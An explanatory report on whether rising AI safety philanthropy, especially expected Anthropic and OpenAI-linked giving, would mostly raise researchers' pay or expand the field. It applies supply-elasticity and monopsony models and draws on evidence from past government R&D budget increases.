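# Salary inflation and rising input costs under growing AI safety budgets

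## Who pays for AI safety work and what the money buys

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to reduce the risks from artificial intelligence, in particular from systems more capable than today's. Its inputs, the things an organisation has to buy to do its work, are skilled people, compute (time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models) and office space. People who grew rich in the AI boom have promised very large sums to charity, and some of that money will probably go to AI safety. How much extra work it buys depends a good deal on whether the inputs become more expensive as the money arrives.

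FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2022, is a convenient example. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (January 2026), reports that funders committed over $30 million during 2025 and sets out a plan to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. Suppose, for simplicity, that its budget for researchers exactly doubles. A year later it may have 30 researchers who each cost the same as before, or the same 15 at twice the cost if each had a rich offer elsewhere that FAR.AI had to match. More likely it ends up in between, with, say, 24 researchers who each cost 25% more than before.

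The quantity effect is the part of a budget increase that buys more inputs, and the price effect is the part that goes on higher prices for the same inputs. With 24 researchers, 60% of the new money has paid for nine more people at the old cost per person, and 40% has covered the increase in cost per person for all 24.

That definition covers only "the same inputs". If FAR.AI pays more because it now hires more experienced people, it is buying something different, and at least part of the extra cost is not a price effect. The result also depends on whose budget is measured. If FAR.AI doubled its staff at the old salaries by hiring 15 people away from other safety groups, its own accounts would show a pure quantity effect, but the field as a whole would have gained nobody.

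### Buyers and funders

Safety nonprofits, meaning charities and institutes whose main work is reducing risks from AI, are one of several groups that employ safety researchers. Besides FAR.AI, they include METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research. Universities employ professors and doctoral students on the subject, and several governments run their own institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, have in-house safety teams. These labs include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All of these employers recruit machine-learning researchers, so a raise at one tends to make it harder for the others to hire and keep staff.

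The labs pay for safety work out of revenue and investors' money, and it is hard to say even in principle how much they spend. Anthropic explained in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it keeps its research on safety and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) in the company because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. Any figure for a lab's "safety spending" therefore depends on where one draws the line between safety work and commercial work.

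A handful of philanthropies supply most of the AI safety money that doesn't come from labs or governments. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna set up. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 across all its causes, which include global health and animal welfare, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Its technical AI safety grantmakers gave out $140 million in 2025, after roughly tripling their grants in a year, the newsletter The Counterfactual reports. That figure excludes grants for AI policy work.

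FAR.AI's backers include several of the other funders, among them Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money. The AI Safety Fund also backs FAR.AI and is supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of the frontier labs, so some lab money reaches nonprofits that way. Private funders also contribute to government programmes. Open Philanthropy provided $5 million of the $20 million that the US National Science Foundation announced for safety research in 2023 and 2024. Adding up funders' totals can therefore count the same dollar twice, and the $140 million is best read as a minimum for yearly philanthropic spending on the field.

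### What a safety nonprofit spends its money on

The best public source on a US nonprofit's costs is Form 990, the yearly tax filing in which it discloses its spending, staff numbers and the pay of its best-paid people. The share of spending that goes to wages can differ widely, as returns from two Berkeley organisations in the early 2020s show. Wages took about 63% of spending at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which then worked mostly on theory, and about 30% at Redwood Research, which runs experiments on language models.

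Employing someone in the US typically costs around 30% more than their salary, because of payroll taxes, health insurance and retirement benefits. With that rule of thumb, the budgets divide roughly as follows.

| | MIRI | Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 63% | 30% |
| Payroll taxes and benefits (estimate) | 19% | 9% |
| Compute, premises, travel, events and everything else | 19% | 61% |

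The last row would ideally be split into several. Form 990 has separate lines for occupancy and information technology but none for compute, which an accountant can enter under technology or other expenses. Experiments need more compute than theory, which probably explains part of the gap between the two organisations. However, these accounts are old, and a small nonprofit's ratio can jump with one unusual year.

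If staff costs rise by 10% everywhere and nothing else changes, an organisation with MIRI's mix of spending needs about 8% more money to do the same work, and one with Redwood's mix needs about 4% more. The organisation with Redwood's mix is more exposed to changes in the price of chips and buildings.

FAR.AI's plans include much besides research salaries. Its new commitments also cover a technical governance team, a programme for more than 20 fellows a year, and a workshop series that will grow from two events a year to three, and it runs a shared office in Berkeley. Because the $30 million pays for these other activities too, and the announcement doesn't say over what period FAR.AI will spend it, dividing the total by 30 researchers to get $1 million each doesn't show what a researcher costs.

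### Where the expected money would come from

The sums that people in the field now discuss are far larger than $140 million a year, and they come from shares in two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. The figures for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, come from a tax filing that the New York Times obtained, as excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The figures for Anthropic, which first sold shares to the public on November 18, 2026, at $83 each, come from Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026).

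| Pool | Value | When large sums could move | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI | $167 billion on December 31, 2025 | Some grants already paid; no sale date for the stake | Slashdot |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion on November 23, 2026 | No timetable | Canelakes |
| Shares pledged by Anthropic employees, with the company's match | About $70 billion on November 23, 2026 | Mostly from spring 2027 | Canelakes |
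| Anthropic co-founders' pledge | $112 billion at the November 18 share price | Partly from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 | Canelakes |

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for every share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for every share a newer employee pledges. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that the company would add another $53 billion, at a share price of $95. The employee figure in the table, $70 billion, is that total recalculated at $87.64, the closing price on November 23.

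Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their personal equity. In October, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, counted 1.69 billion founder shares and valued the pledge at $79.4 billion, using the price from the last private funding round. Four weeks later the pledge was worth $112 billion, and its value could fall just as fast. The pledges also aren't binding. Anthropic's filing for the share sale describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with recipients and timing still open.

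As of early December 2026, little of the total is cash. OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly. At Anthropic, a lockup (a period after a flotation in which insiders may not sell) keeps most employees from selling or giving away most of their shares for up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, though it could end sooner after first-quarter results. The founders' lockup lasts up to 365 days, with an earlier release for some of their shares. Even after the lockups end, the money may be slow to reach AI safety groups, because many employees give through donor-advised funds. Donors can recommend grants from these accounts at any later time, and US law sets no yearly minimum for paying money out of them. Expected funding for AI safety has failed to arrive before. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 as a major new funder and had collapsed by November, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it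 went bankrupt.

### From pledges to safety grants

People disagree about how fast rich donors will spend. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) added up the OpenAI Foundation's stake and the pledges of Anthropic's founders and employees at May 2026 valuations and got about $370 billion. If the owners want to spend 10% of that a year, the total is $37 billion a year. If valuations double and the rate rises to 15%, it is around $100 billion. She called 10% conservative because foundations pay out 5% to 9% of their assets on average and donor-advised funds 20% to 25%.

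The philanthropy consultancy Geneva Global, in *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), thinks this is far too high. It agrees with Nick Allardice, head of the charity GiveDirectly, who estimates that the ultra-wealthy usually give about 1.2% of their assets a year. That rate, applied to Ransohoff's total, would produce $4.4 billion a year. The disagreement is over whether AI donors will give like other very rich people. Those who expect them to give faster point to the urgency many of them feel about AI, an argument that is reasonable but so far untested.

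The OpenAI Foundation, the one large pool already paying out, offers a little evidence. It approved $1 billion of grant commitments in the eight months to December 2026 and has paid several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same filing. At that pace it commits $1.5 billion a year, or 0.9% of the value of its stake at the end of 2025, which is nearer to Allardice's number than to Ransohoff's. But the foundation granted only $41 million in all of 2025, so its pace is rising steeply and the comparison may look quite different in a year.

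Very little of this money is labelled as AI safety funding. *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (理财随手记, 2026) reports that $40.5 million of the OpenAI Foundation's 2025 grants went to 208 community nonprofits, but the article is labelled as AI-generated, so it is weak support. The foundation lists "AI Resilience" among its three initial programmes, alongside life sciences, and describes it as technical work to get the most from AI while reducing its risks. Some safety research would fit that description, but so would much else.

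Anthropic has suggested using its company-owned fund for large gifts to traditional nonprofits, direct payments to groups of people, and help for workers whom AI displaces. Canelakes lists other recent commitments by the company, including $200 million for research on AI and jobs, $150 million for a program that places early-career workers at nonprofits, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. The commitment closest to AI safety is $40 million for Public First Action, which lobbies for AI safeguards. Employees will choose where their own gifts go, and Pollard found that global health and animal welfare groups were already preparing to receive them.

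But the field is small enough that even a small share of this money would change it. The four pools in the table total about $420 billion. At the sceptics' rate of 1.2% a year, and assuming purely for illustration that 5% of the giving goes to AI safety, the field would receive about $250 million a year, nearly twice what Coefficient Giving's technical team granted in 2025. Coefficient Giving may also give more, as its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that it wants to spend faster because of these trends.

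A writer in The Counterfactual argues that the field cannot absorb billions for research, because only a few thousand people work on AI risk and there are too few grantmakers to direct the money. The writer would put much of it into media campaigns and lobbying instead, but also wants to pay "top dollar" to bring senior researchers over from the labs. These positions are in tension. Extra research money mostly raises what researchers cost if their number is more or less fixed, but the higher pay leads to more work being done if it draws in people who would otherwise have done something else.

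### Costs that would rise anyway

A safety nonprofit's costs can also rise because frontier labs and the rest of the AI industry, which have far more to spend, want many of the same people, chips and buildings. Imported inflation is the rise in safety organisations' costs that comes from this outside demand and would happen even without new safety funding. An example is Redwood having to raise salaries to keep its staff after a lab raises its offers. If Redwood and FAR.AI instead bid against each other for the same candidate because both have received large grants, the resulting rise is not imported. Donors can do something about that kind of rise by coordinating or by paying to train more people, but they can do very little about imported inflation except budget for it.

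Pay increases caused by donations will be hard to distinguish from those caused by competition with labs, because rising lab share prices contribute to both. Labs pay their staff partly in shares, so the rise in Anthropic's share value that added more than $30 billion to the founders' pledge within a month also raised the value of what an Anthropic researcher might give up by leaving for a nonprofit. In 2027, a nonprofit may well have both more generous donors and more expensive candidates. An increase in pay after the donations arrive will not be enough to show that the donations caused it. That would require an estimate of what the same staff would have cost without the donations.

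## How a larger budget divides between higher prices and more work

A simple model of supply and demand can roughly estimate how much donations alone would raise pay. In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, a paper on US government support for research, the economist Paul Romer (2001) starts from the fact that spending on researchers equals their number times their average wage. He first considers the extreme case in which the number of scientists and engineers does not respond to pay. Every extra dollar then goes into wages, and the country gets no more research.

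A single company can grow by hiring scientists from others, but Romer points out that if the total number of scientists is fixed, companies cannot all expand. The same is true of AI safety groups that all receive larger grants in the same year.

How close the field is to that extreme depends on its supply elasticity, the percentage by which the amount of an input supplied rises when its price rises by 1%. A 1% raise brings in 4% more people if the elasticity is 4, but only 0.25% more if it is 0.25.

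### The split when safety groups are the only buyers

Let L be the number of researchers on offer, w their pay and ε the supply elasticity. The simplest supply curve has the same elasticity at every level of pay:

L = A·w^ε

Here A is a constant that covers everything besides pay that affects how many people are available. Total spending E is w·L, which equals A·w^(1+ε). If the budget grows by a factor g, then w^(1+ε) has to grow by the factor g too. It follows that

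pay grows by the factor g^(1/(1+ε))

staff grows by the factor g^(ε/(1+ε))

and the two factors multiply to g, as they should. If the budget doubles, g is 2.

| Supply elasticity | Rise in pay | Rise in staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 74% | 15% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 4 | 15% | 74% |

When a budget doubles, the new money equals the old budget, so the percentage rise in staff equals the share of the new money that goes to the quantity effect. At an elasticity of 1, that share is 41%. The other 59% goes to the price effect, because new staff receive the higher pay as well as existing staff. The earlier example, in which FAR.AI ended up with 24 researchers, corresponds to an elasticity of about 2.1.

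The split also depends on the size of the increase, which matters because the field's funding may soon multiply. At an elasticity of 1, a small budget increase divides about equally between the price and quantity effects. If the budget grew tenfold, pay and staff would each rise to 3.2 times their old level, and only 24% of the new money would go to the quantity effect.

The factor g refers to all spending on these researchers, which may grow by less than one donor's gifts suggest. Romer treats this as a separate problem. A subsidy may partly replace money that companies would have spent anyway, and any remaining increase may still go into wages. The same could happen with a new AI safety funder if older funders move their money to other causes in response.

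### Other employers in the market

Safety groups usually compete with other buyers for the same inputs. An engineer who can train large models, for example, can also work for a frontier lab, a bank or a start-up. The safety field therefore faces a residual supply, the amount of an input left at a given price after all other buyers have taken what they want. Blair and Harrison (1991), in *Antitrust Policy and Monopsony*, use this idea to analyse a large buyer that competes with small ones. They subtract the small buyers' demand from total supply at each price to get the supply curve that the large buyer faces.

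Residual supply responds to pay in two ways. Higher pay brings more people into the occupation and leads other employers to hire fewer of them. Suppose 1,000 people work in an occupation, 20 of them on AI safety. Suppose also that the total supply elasticity is 0.2 and that other employers cut their staff by 0.5% for every 1% rise in pay. If pay rises by 1%, the occupation gains 2 people and the other employers let go of 4.9 of their 980. That leaves 6.9 more people for the safety field, an increase of 34.5%. So supply can look almost perfectly elastic to a small buyer even when the total number of workers hardly responds to pay.

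Now suppose that 500 of the 1,000 work on AI safety. The same 1% raise again adds 2 people, and the other employers, who have only 500, release 2.5. The safety field can hire 4.5 more people, or 0.9% of its staff.

In general, let s be the safety field's share of the hires, ε the total supply elasticity, and η the size of the other buyers' demand elasticity, meaning the percentage by which they cut hiring when pay rises by 1%. Then

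residual supply elasticity = ε/s + η(1−s)/s

Competition lawyers use the reciprocal of the same expression. *Buyer Power*, Stucke's slides on the law of powerful buyers, gives Blair and Harrison's "buying power index" as s/(ε+η(1−s)). The index measures how far a buyer with market share s can move the price away from its competitive level. A buyer with a high index can push the price down by buying less, and will also push it up a lot if it suddenly wants more.

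Putting the residual elasticity into the formulas for a doubled budget, with ε at 0.2 and η at 0.5, gives these results.

| Safety field's share of hires | Residual supply elasticity | Rise in pay | Rise in safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34.5 | 2% | 96% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 44% | 39% |
| 100% | 0.2 | 78% | 12% |

The values of ε and η are illustrative. The formula is also a local approximation, accurate only for small changes. As the safety field hires, its share of the market grows and its residual supply becomes less elastic. If total supply and the other buyers' demand keep the same elasticities, solving the whole model gives a rise in pay of 2.8% in the first row and 49% in the second. Both figures are somewhat higher than the formula's estimates, but the contrast between the rows remains.

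Large increases in donors' budgets therefore have little effect on the pay of general machine-learning engineers, but they can greatly raise the pay of people whom only safety organisations want. Examples are a manager who knows the small safety field well enough to choose its research projects, or a specialist in testing whether a model would sabotage the safeguards around it. If the labs' own safety teams also want to hire the specialist, a nonprofit's grants have less effect on the specialist's pay.

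Government research money also seems to have raised pay unevenly. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) found that this funding raised wages most in specialties related to defence. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* notes that mining, civil and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, got no such raises.

Blair and Harrison would include in a labor market all the employers that workers regard as reasonably good substitutes, so two engineers with identical skills can belong to different markets. Suppose one would be equally happy at a lab or a nonprofit, while the other refuses on principle to work for a lab and would consider only a few safety groups. The safety field then makes up close to 100% of the second engineer's market. Such people may also have taken the job at lower pay. Romer cites work by Scott Stern which found that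 PhD scientists accept substantially lower wages to keep doing science. When safety groups bid against each other for people who were committed to the field anyway, the money raises pay and adds very few researchers.

In the model, imported inflation can be much larger than the effect of donations. In the market where safety has 2% of the hires, if other employers' demand for staff rises by 10% at any given level of pay, pay goes up by about 14%, five times as much as it would if every safety budget doubled. A nonprofit whose budget stays the same then has to shrink by about 12%. In a market like that, the AI industry is a more likely cause of a safety group's rising salary bill than other donors are.

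A high residual elasticity lets the safety field grow cheaply, but mainly by drawing people away from other work. In the first example, 4.9 of the 6.9 people who became available to the field came from other employers. How much good this does depends on what they would have done in those jobs.

### Equal pay inside an organisation

An organisation can face steep hiring costs even when the market as a whole is elastic, because it may not be able to pay a new hire more than existing colleagues. Suppose a safety nonprofit has 20 researchers who earn $250,000 each, and the next good candidate won't accept less than $300,000. If only the new hire gets the higher salary, the hire costs $300,000 a year. If the nonprofit raises everyone to $300,000, it pays the other 20 an extra $1 million, so the hire costs $1.3 million a year.

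Economists call this the marginal factor cost, the increase in an employer's total spending when it takes on one more unit of an input. Blair and Harrison write it for labour as the wage plus the number of existing staff times the raise that each extra hire makes necessary. In terms of elasticity it comes to w(1 + 1/ε). The nonprofit in the example needs a 20% raise to get 5% more staff, so its elasticity is 0.25, and the formula gives $1.25 million. (The formula assumes very small steps, hence the difference from $1.3 million.)

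The nonprofit's accounts would not make the full cost of a new hire easy to see. Its average salary has risen from $250,000 to $300,000, and a donor who divides the salary bill by the number of staff might conclude that another researcher costs $300,000. The donor may well want to fund the hire at that price. But $50,000 raises for the 20 existing staff bring the full cost to $1.3 million, and the same donor might prefer to spend that on a different organisation, or on compute for the existing staff.

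An employer could avoid the extra cost by paying each person just enough to get them. Stucke mentions this as one reason a powerful buyer doesn't always buy less. A buyer that can pay each seller a different price doesn't have to pay them all the high price of the last unit. Safety nonprofits can do a little of this with signing bonuses, higher job grades or individual negotiation. It gets harder when colleagues know each other's salaries, and people who learn they earn $50,000 less for the same work may leave or lose their enthusiasm. Giving existing staff raises worth half of the difference, instead of all of it, would lower the cost of the hire to $800,000.

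The same arithmetic applies to the whole field when one funder pays for most of it. At a residual elasticity of 34.5, the true cost of another researcher is 1.03 times the salary. At 0.9 it is 2.1 times, because the raise spreads to all the other researchers the funder supports. A nonprofit that pays for only a few of these researchers has no reason to count the effect of its offers on other organisations' salary bills, so organisations with the same donor can end up using that donor's money to bid up pay.

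Employers that agree on a salary scale could run into competition law in the US. Blair and Harrison describe a 1948 case in which sugar refiners in northern California had agreed on a formula for paying beet growers. The Supreme Court held the agreement unlawful even though buyers had made it and it lowered prices. That case concerned beets rather than salaries, and lawyers would need to judge whether a particular arrangement among charities was legal. Donors have more freedom to coordinate on which organisations they fund and how quickly those organisations grow.

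### The first year and later years

A supply elasticity applies to a particular length of time. In the months after a large grant, almost all candidates already have the skills, so higher pay mostly moves existing researchers between employers. Over several years, higher pay can also lead more people to learn to do the work.

Engineering is the best-studied case. Kuehn and Salzman summarise research which found that the supply of engineers lags behind demand because the degree is long and its content tightly prescribed. Companies cannot easily find substitutes in the meantime, so wages can rise considerably in the short term. A workshop report from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory bodies, lists further obstacles, including the retraining needed to change fields and students' ignorance of which fields are opening up. In a small experiment by Romer, a research assistant began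 the application process at ten top graduate departments in each of six science and engineering subjects. None of the 60 provided the distribution of its graduates' salaries, even after a second request, whereas seven of ten business schools included salary information in their first packet. A raise will do little to attract students who don't know what the career pays.

Over a longer period the response can be strong. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that American students' decisions to enrol in engineering are remarkably sensitive to career prospects. Petroleum engineering, a niche field like AI safety, is a particularly clear example. In the early 2000s a generation of petroleum engineers was retiring just as oil prices rose and companies explored more. According to *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets*, starting salaries rose dramatically, and the number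 of petroleum graduates from US universities quadrupled between 2003 and 2013. Nearly all of the additional graduates were US students.

The elasticities of 0.25 and 4 from the first table can show how the split between pay and staff changes over time. If the lower one applies in the first year after safety budgets double, pay rises by 74% and staff by 15%. If the higher one applies after several years of training, staff ends up 74% above its starting point and pay 15% above. Pay would have to fall by a third from its peak to reach that level. Employers seldom cut salaries, so they would more likely give small raises or none for years. Until pay has adjusted, the budget buys fewer people than the long-run calculation suggests.

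Pay can also overshoot in both directions. If students consider only current salaries, a boom leads many of them to start training at once. They finish together some years later, the glut pushes pay down, the next class is small, and a new shortage follows. Economists call this a cobweb cycle. The National Academies explain in an appendix that the market settles faster when students look further ahead and when people can join without lengthy training. Immigration is one way to add workers without waiting for them to train. Since the US expanded its temporary visas for skilled workers in 1990, the number of engineers can change within about a year, and wage swings have become smaller.

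*Pathways to Adjustment* (Bound, Braga and colleagues, 2013) compares two booms in demand for computer scientists and electrical engineers. The boom of the 1990s raised employment more, and wages less, than the boom of the 1970s did, partly because the pool of skilled workers abroad had grown and immigration had increased.

In AI safety, the time it takes to add qualified staff probably varies a good deal by role. A machine-learning engineer who already has most of the skills can move into the field after a paid training fellowship of several months. Leading a research team takes years of experience, and grants cannot shorten that by much. Nonprofits that try to grow quickly could therefore find plenty of junior staff but have to bid against each other for the few people able to supervise them.

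The supply of workers also depends on people's expectations. Ryoo and Rosen's data fit a model in which students try to forecast future demand for engineers, and anyone considering retraining for AI safety has to make a similar forecast. After the collapse of the FTX Future Fund, a cautious person may well wait to see whether the jobs last. A budget increase that people believe to be permanent should attract more people than a larger one that looks temporary.

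Higher pay in the first year may not be wasted, because it may attract more researchers later. Blair and Harrison discuss a season in which the durum wheat crop failed and macaroni manufacturers agreed to dilute their recipe with farina, which kept the price of durum from rising. The harvest was already fixed, so in that season the agreement only shifted money from farmers to manufacturers. But farmers who expect lower profits plant less wheat in later years. Likewise, if safety organisations held researchers' pay down in a boom, they would save money at first but might have fewer applicants later. How many fewer depends on whether potential researchers look at salaries at all, and Romer doubted that science students did.

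### What the model leaves out

The formulas treat researchers as identical, but a larger budget often changes the mix of people an organisation employs. Suppose an organisation employs 10 junior researchers at $150,000 each and 10 senior ones at $300,000. After a large grant, it employs 10 juniors at $165,000 and 20 seniors at $330,000. Its average cost per researcher rises 22%, from $225,000 to $275,000. Junior and senior researchers each cost only 10% more, and the rest of the increase comes from the larger share of senior staff.

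The error is even larger when the new money is split between higher prices and more work. The organisation's salary bill has grown by $3.75 million. The new team costs $8.25 million and would have cost $7.5 million at the old salaries, so the true price effect is $750,000, or 20% of the increase. A donor who looks only at the average cost per head would put it at $1.5 million, or 40%. The usual public data, such as total wages and staff numbers from tax filings, allow only this average-cost calculation.

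Separating staff by seniority helps, though job titles are a poor measure of quality. If higher pay attracts better senior researchers than before, part of the 10% paid for quality and isn't inflation. Conversely, an organisation that has to raise someone's pay to keep them may promote them to justify it, which makes a price increase look like a more senior team. Following the same people over time avoids the problem of a changing staff mix, but some of their raises reflect skill gained through experience. An estimate of salary inflation in AI safety will include some pay for higher quality, and it is hard to know how much.

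A count of new hires also misses the benefit of retention. In the equal-pay example, $1.3 million seemed to buy one additional researcher. But suppose three of the 20 would have left for better-paid jobs without the raise. The organisation would then have had 17 people at $250,000, for $4.25 million a year. With the raise and the new hire, it has 21 at $300,000, for $6.3 million. The extra $2.05 million pays for four more people, at about $510,000 each. That is still about twice the old salary, but much less than $1.3 million, and the calculation leaves out the months a new person would need to learn a departed colleague's work.

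A larger budget can also buy more equipment. Romer concedes that a research subsidy can pay for more computers and laboratory equipment even when the number of scientists is fixed, but he thinks a government that wants this should fund the equipment directly, since equipment made up only 5% to 7% of research spending at universities. His objection is weaker for AI safety groups that run large experiments and spend a good part of their budgets on compute. If such a group can't find more researchers at a reasonable price, it can give its current researchers more compute. They may get more done, although each additional chip probably helps less than the one before.

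Part of the money that goes into higher pay is what economists call producer surplus, the difference between what someone receives and the least they would have accepted. For society, this surplus is a transfer from donors to staff, minus taxes, whereas moving a researcher to AI safety from other work leaves that work undone. For a donor who wants to reduce risks from AI, the transfer is still a cost, because the same dollars could have paid for something else. The cost is smaller if the staff give some of the money away. If the 20 researchers who each got a $50,000 raise donate a tenth of their raises, $100,000 of the $1 million goes to charities, though not necessarily to ones that work on AI.

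## What happened when governments raised science budgets

The elasticities used so far are assumptions. The nearest thing to a measurement comes from government research budgets, which have sometimes grown about as fast as AI safety funding may soon grow. Economists have studied how those increases affected researchers' pay and, in a few cases, what the extra money achieved.

### Federal money and scientists' pay

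Goolsbee related US federal spending on research and development to the pay of scientists and engineers from 1968 to 1994. He took the pay data from the Current Population Survey, a government survey of households' jobs and earnings. The period is suitable because federal research spending changed so much: Congress cut it after the moon landings, and the Reagan administration's military build-up raised it again.

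*Heart of Darkness* (David and Hall, 2000) gives his central estimate as 0.22, with a standard error of 0.03. This means a 10% increase in federal research spending raised scientists' and engineers' pay by about 2.2% in the short run, with a plausible range of roughly 1.6% to 2.8%. Physicists and aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers gained in particular, according to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*. Civil and mining engineers missed out, as mentioned earlier, which suggests that the research money was the cause, because a general boom would have raised their pay too. The estimate could still be somewhat high, because defence research budgets tend to grow along with weapons orders, and the companies that fill those orders also hire engineers.

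If the government spent its whole research budget on salaries, an estimate of 0.22 would mean that 22 cents of each extra dollar went to higher pay for people it already supported, and 78 cents to more people. In the earlier model, this means the government faced a residual supply elasticity of about 3.5. But other employers had to match the raises. If they employed as many researchers as the government funded, keeping them all would have cost those employers another 22 cents per extra federal dollar.

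Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50% too high because they ignore the rise in wages. If so, the government got only 67 to 77% of the effect those estimates implied. The 22 cents alone would make an estimate 28% too high, close to the bottom of his range. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* says "most of the money" goes into higher salaries, but Goolsbee wrote "a significant fraction", and the 22 cents fits his wording better.

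The effect also seems to fade, as one would expect if higher pay slowly draws in more scientists. Incomes responded less to the average of the past four years' spending than to current spending, and from this David and Hall infer a medium- to long-run figure of about 0.10. That figure deserves less weight than the short-run estimate because it is their inference from one of his results.

### Effects on private research

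Goolsbee also argued that government money reduces research at companies that receive none of it, an effect economists call crowding out. His example is a computer manufacturer without federal funding. When federal projects bid up the pay of electrical engineers, the manufacturer has to pay its own engineers more, so it can employ fewer of them on the same research budget.

Crowding out can be invisible in spending figures. Suppose a manufacturer has 100 engineers at $100,000 each, pay rises by 10%, and the company cuts back to 95 engineers. Its research spending rises from $10 million to $10.45 million, even though its research staff shrinks by 5%. In David and Hall's model, which assumes a fixed number of researchers, more government spending always leaves private companies with fewer researchers, but private spending in dollars can rise or fall. With Goolsbee's estimate in the model, private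 spending rises only if the government's share of research is below about 22%.

The US government's share fell from about 60% to 36% over the years Goolsbee studied. By this reckoning, private spending should have fallen even in dollars whenever the government spent more. Yet David and Hall acknowledge that many studies of the US found the opposite. This could be because public research makes private researchers more productive, so companies want more of them, or because the number of researchers isn't fixed over the longer run. David and Hall calculate that private companies end up with more researchers only if the supply elasticity is above nine times the government's share, or about 3.2 at a share of 36%. That is a high elasticity for an occupation that takes many years of training.

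The Netherlands uses a different kind of subsidy, a tax scheme that covers part of the wages companies pay their research workers. Lokshin and Mohnen (2013), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, calculated how generous the scheme was to each company in each year from 1997 to 2004. They estimated that the elasticity of the research wage with respect to the fraction of the wage covered was 0.2 in the short run and 0.24 in the long run. Their earlier paper, *Wage effects of R&D tax incentives* (2008), put the effect at about 0.1, smaller than the effect on real research investment.

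The Dutch 0.2 and Goolsbee's 0.22 are similar only by coincidence, because the first measures the response to the share of a wage that is subsidised and the second the response to a national budget. The Dutch method may also miss part of the effect because it compares companies that got different amounts of support, which makes a raise that spread equally to all of them hard to detect. It does detect companies sharing their subsidy with their staff, which can happen even without a national shortage. A safety nonprofit with a generous new grant might likewise raise pay just because its researchers know the money is there.

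### High returns despite higher pay

*The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023, revised December 2025) estimates that US government research outside defence has earned returns of 140 to 210% since the Second World War. This suggests that government research can be good value even if a fifth or more of a budget increase goes into wages.

The main difficulty in such a study is that budgets don't change at random. Congress may spend more on research during a recession, for example, when the economy would have recovered anyway. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore recorded how much money Congress approved for research at five agencies, including NASA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), for every fiscal year from 1947 to 2019. They kept the 257 large changes, defined as increases of at least 5% or cuts of at least 2.5% after inflation. They then read budget documents,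 presidential speeches, committee reports and newspapers to find out why each one happened. They excluded 46 changes that Congress had made in response to the state of the economy, such as the extra NIH money in the 2009 stimulus package.

They used the remaining changes to trace what happened to the economy over the next 15 years, controlling for earlier trends in productivity, research and the stock market. Productivity here means the part of output that more labour or machines cannot explain. After an increase in non-defence research money, productivity didn't change noticeably for several years. It then rose slowly, and after 15 years it was about 0.2% higher for each 1% that the increase had added to the government's stock of research. Patents, doctorates in science and engineering, and the number of working researchers also rose.

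A rough calculation shows how the return can exceed 100%. The government's stock of non-defence research has averaged only 3.9% of GDP. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that a 1% larger stock directly raises output by about 0.06%, after removing the effect of the roads, schools and other public works that tended to follow the research money. So adding 0.039% of GDP to the stock yields 0.06% of GDP a year, or about $1.50 a year for each dollar added. The result is sensitive to the method, and an earlier version of the paper gave a range of 180 to 204%. But Gullo, Page and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the economic and budgetary effects of research investments*, point out that Arnaud Dyèvre reached similar conclusions with a quite different approach, based on individual companies and their patents.

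A policy can have both a large wage effect and a high return, because the return is measured per dollar spent and so already includes whatever went into higher pay. If 78 cents of each dollar bought additional research and the whole dollar earned 150%, the additional research earned 192%. The wage effect reduced the policy's benefit, but the policy was still very good. A donor who thinks safety research is worth several times its cost could reason the same way.

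The two papers also cover partly different spending and different periods. The raises Goolsbee found were largest in defence specialties, while the high return is for non-defence research only. Fieldhouse and Mertens found little evidence that defence research raised productivity within 15 years, perhaps because much of it is secret or goes into developing particular weapons. Pay can respond within a year, but the productivity gains became clear only after about eight years, by which time new doctoral students had finished their training.

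The disagreement about crowding out is more direct. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that private research spending rose a little after non-defence increases and more after defence increases, though the rise after defence increases later reversed. Some of that extra spending may be higher wages, as with the computer manufacturer. The growth in the number of researchers is harder to explain as higher wages, so the supply of researchers in the US was clearly not fixed over a decade or more.

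### The doubling of the NIH budget

Congress roughly doubled the budget of the NIH, the main funder of basic biological research in the US, from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) examines the episode as a warning for other sciences.

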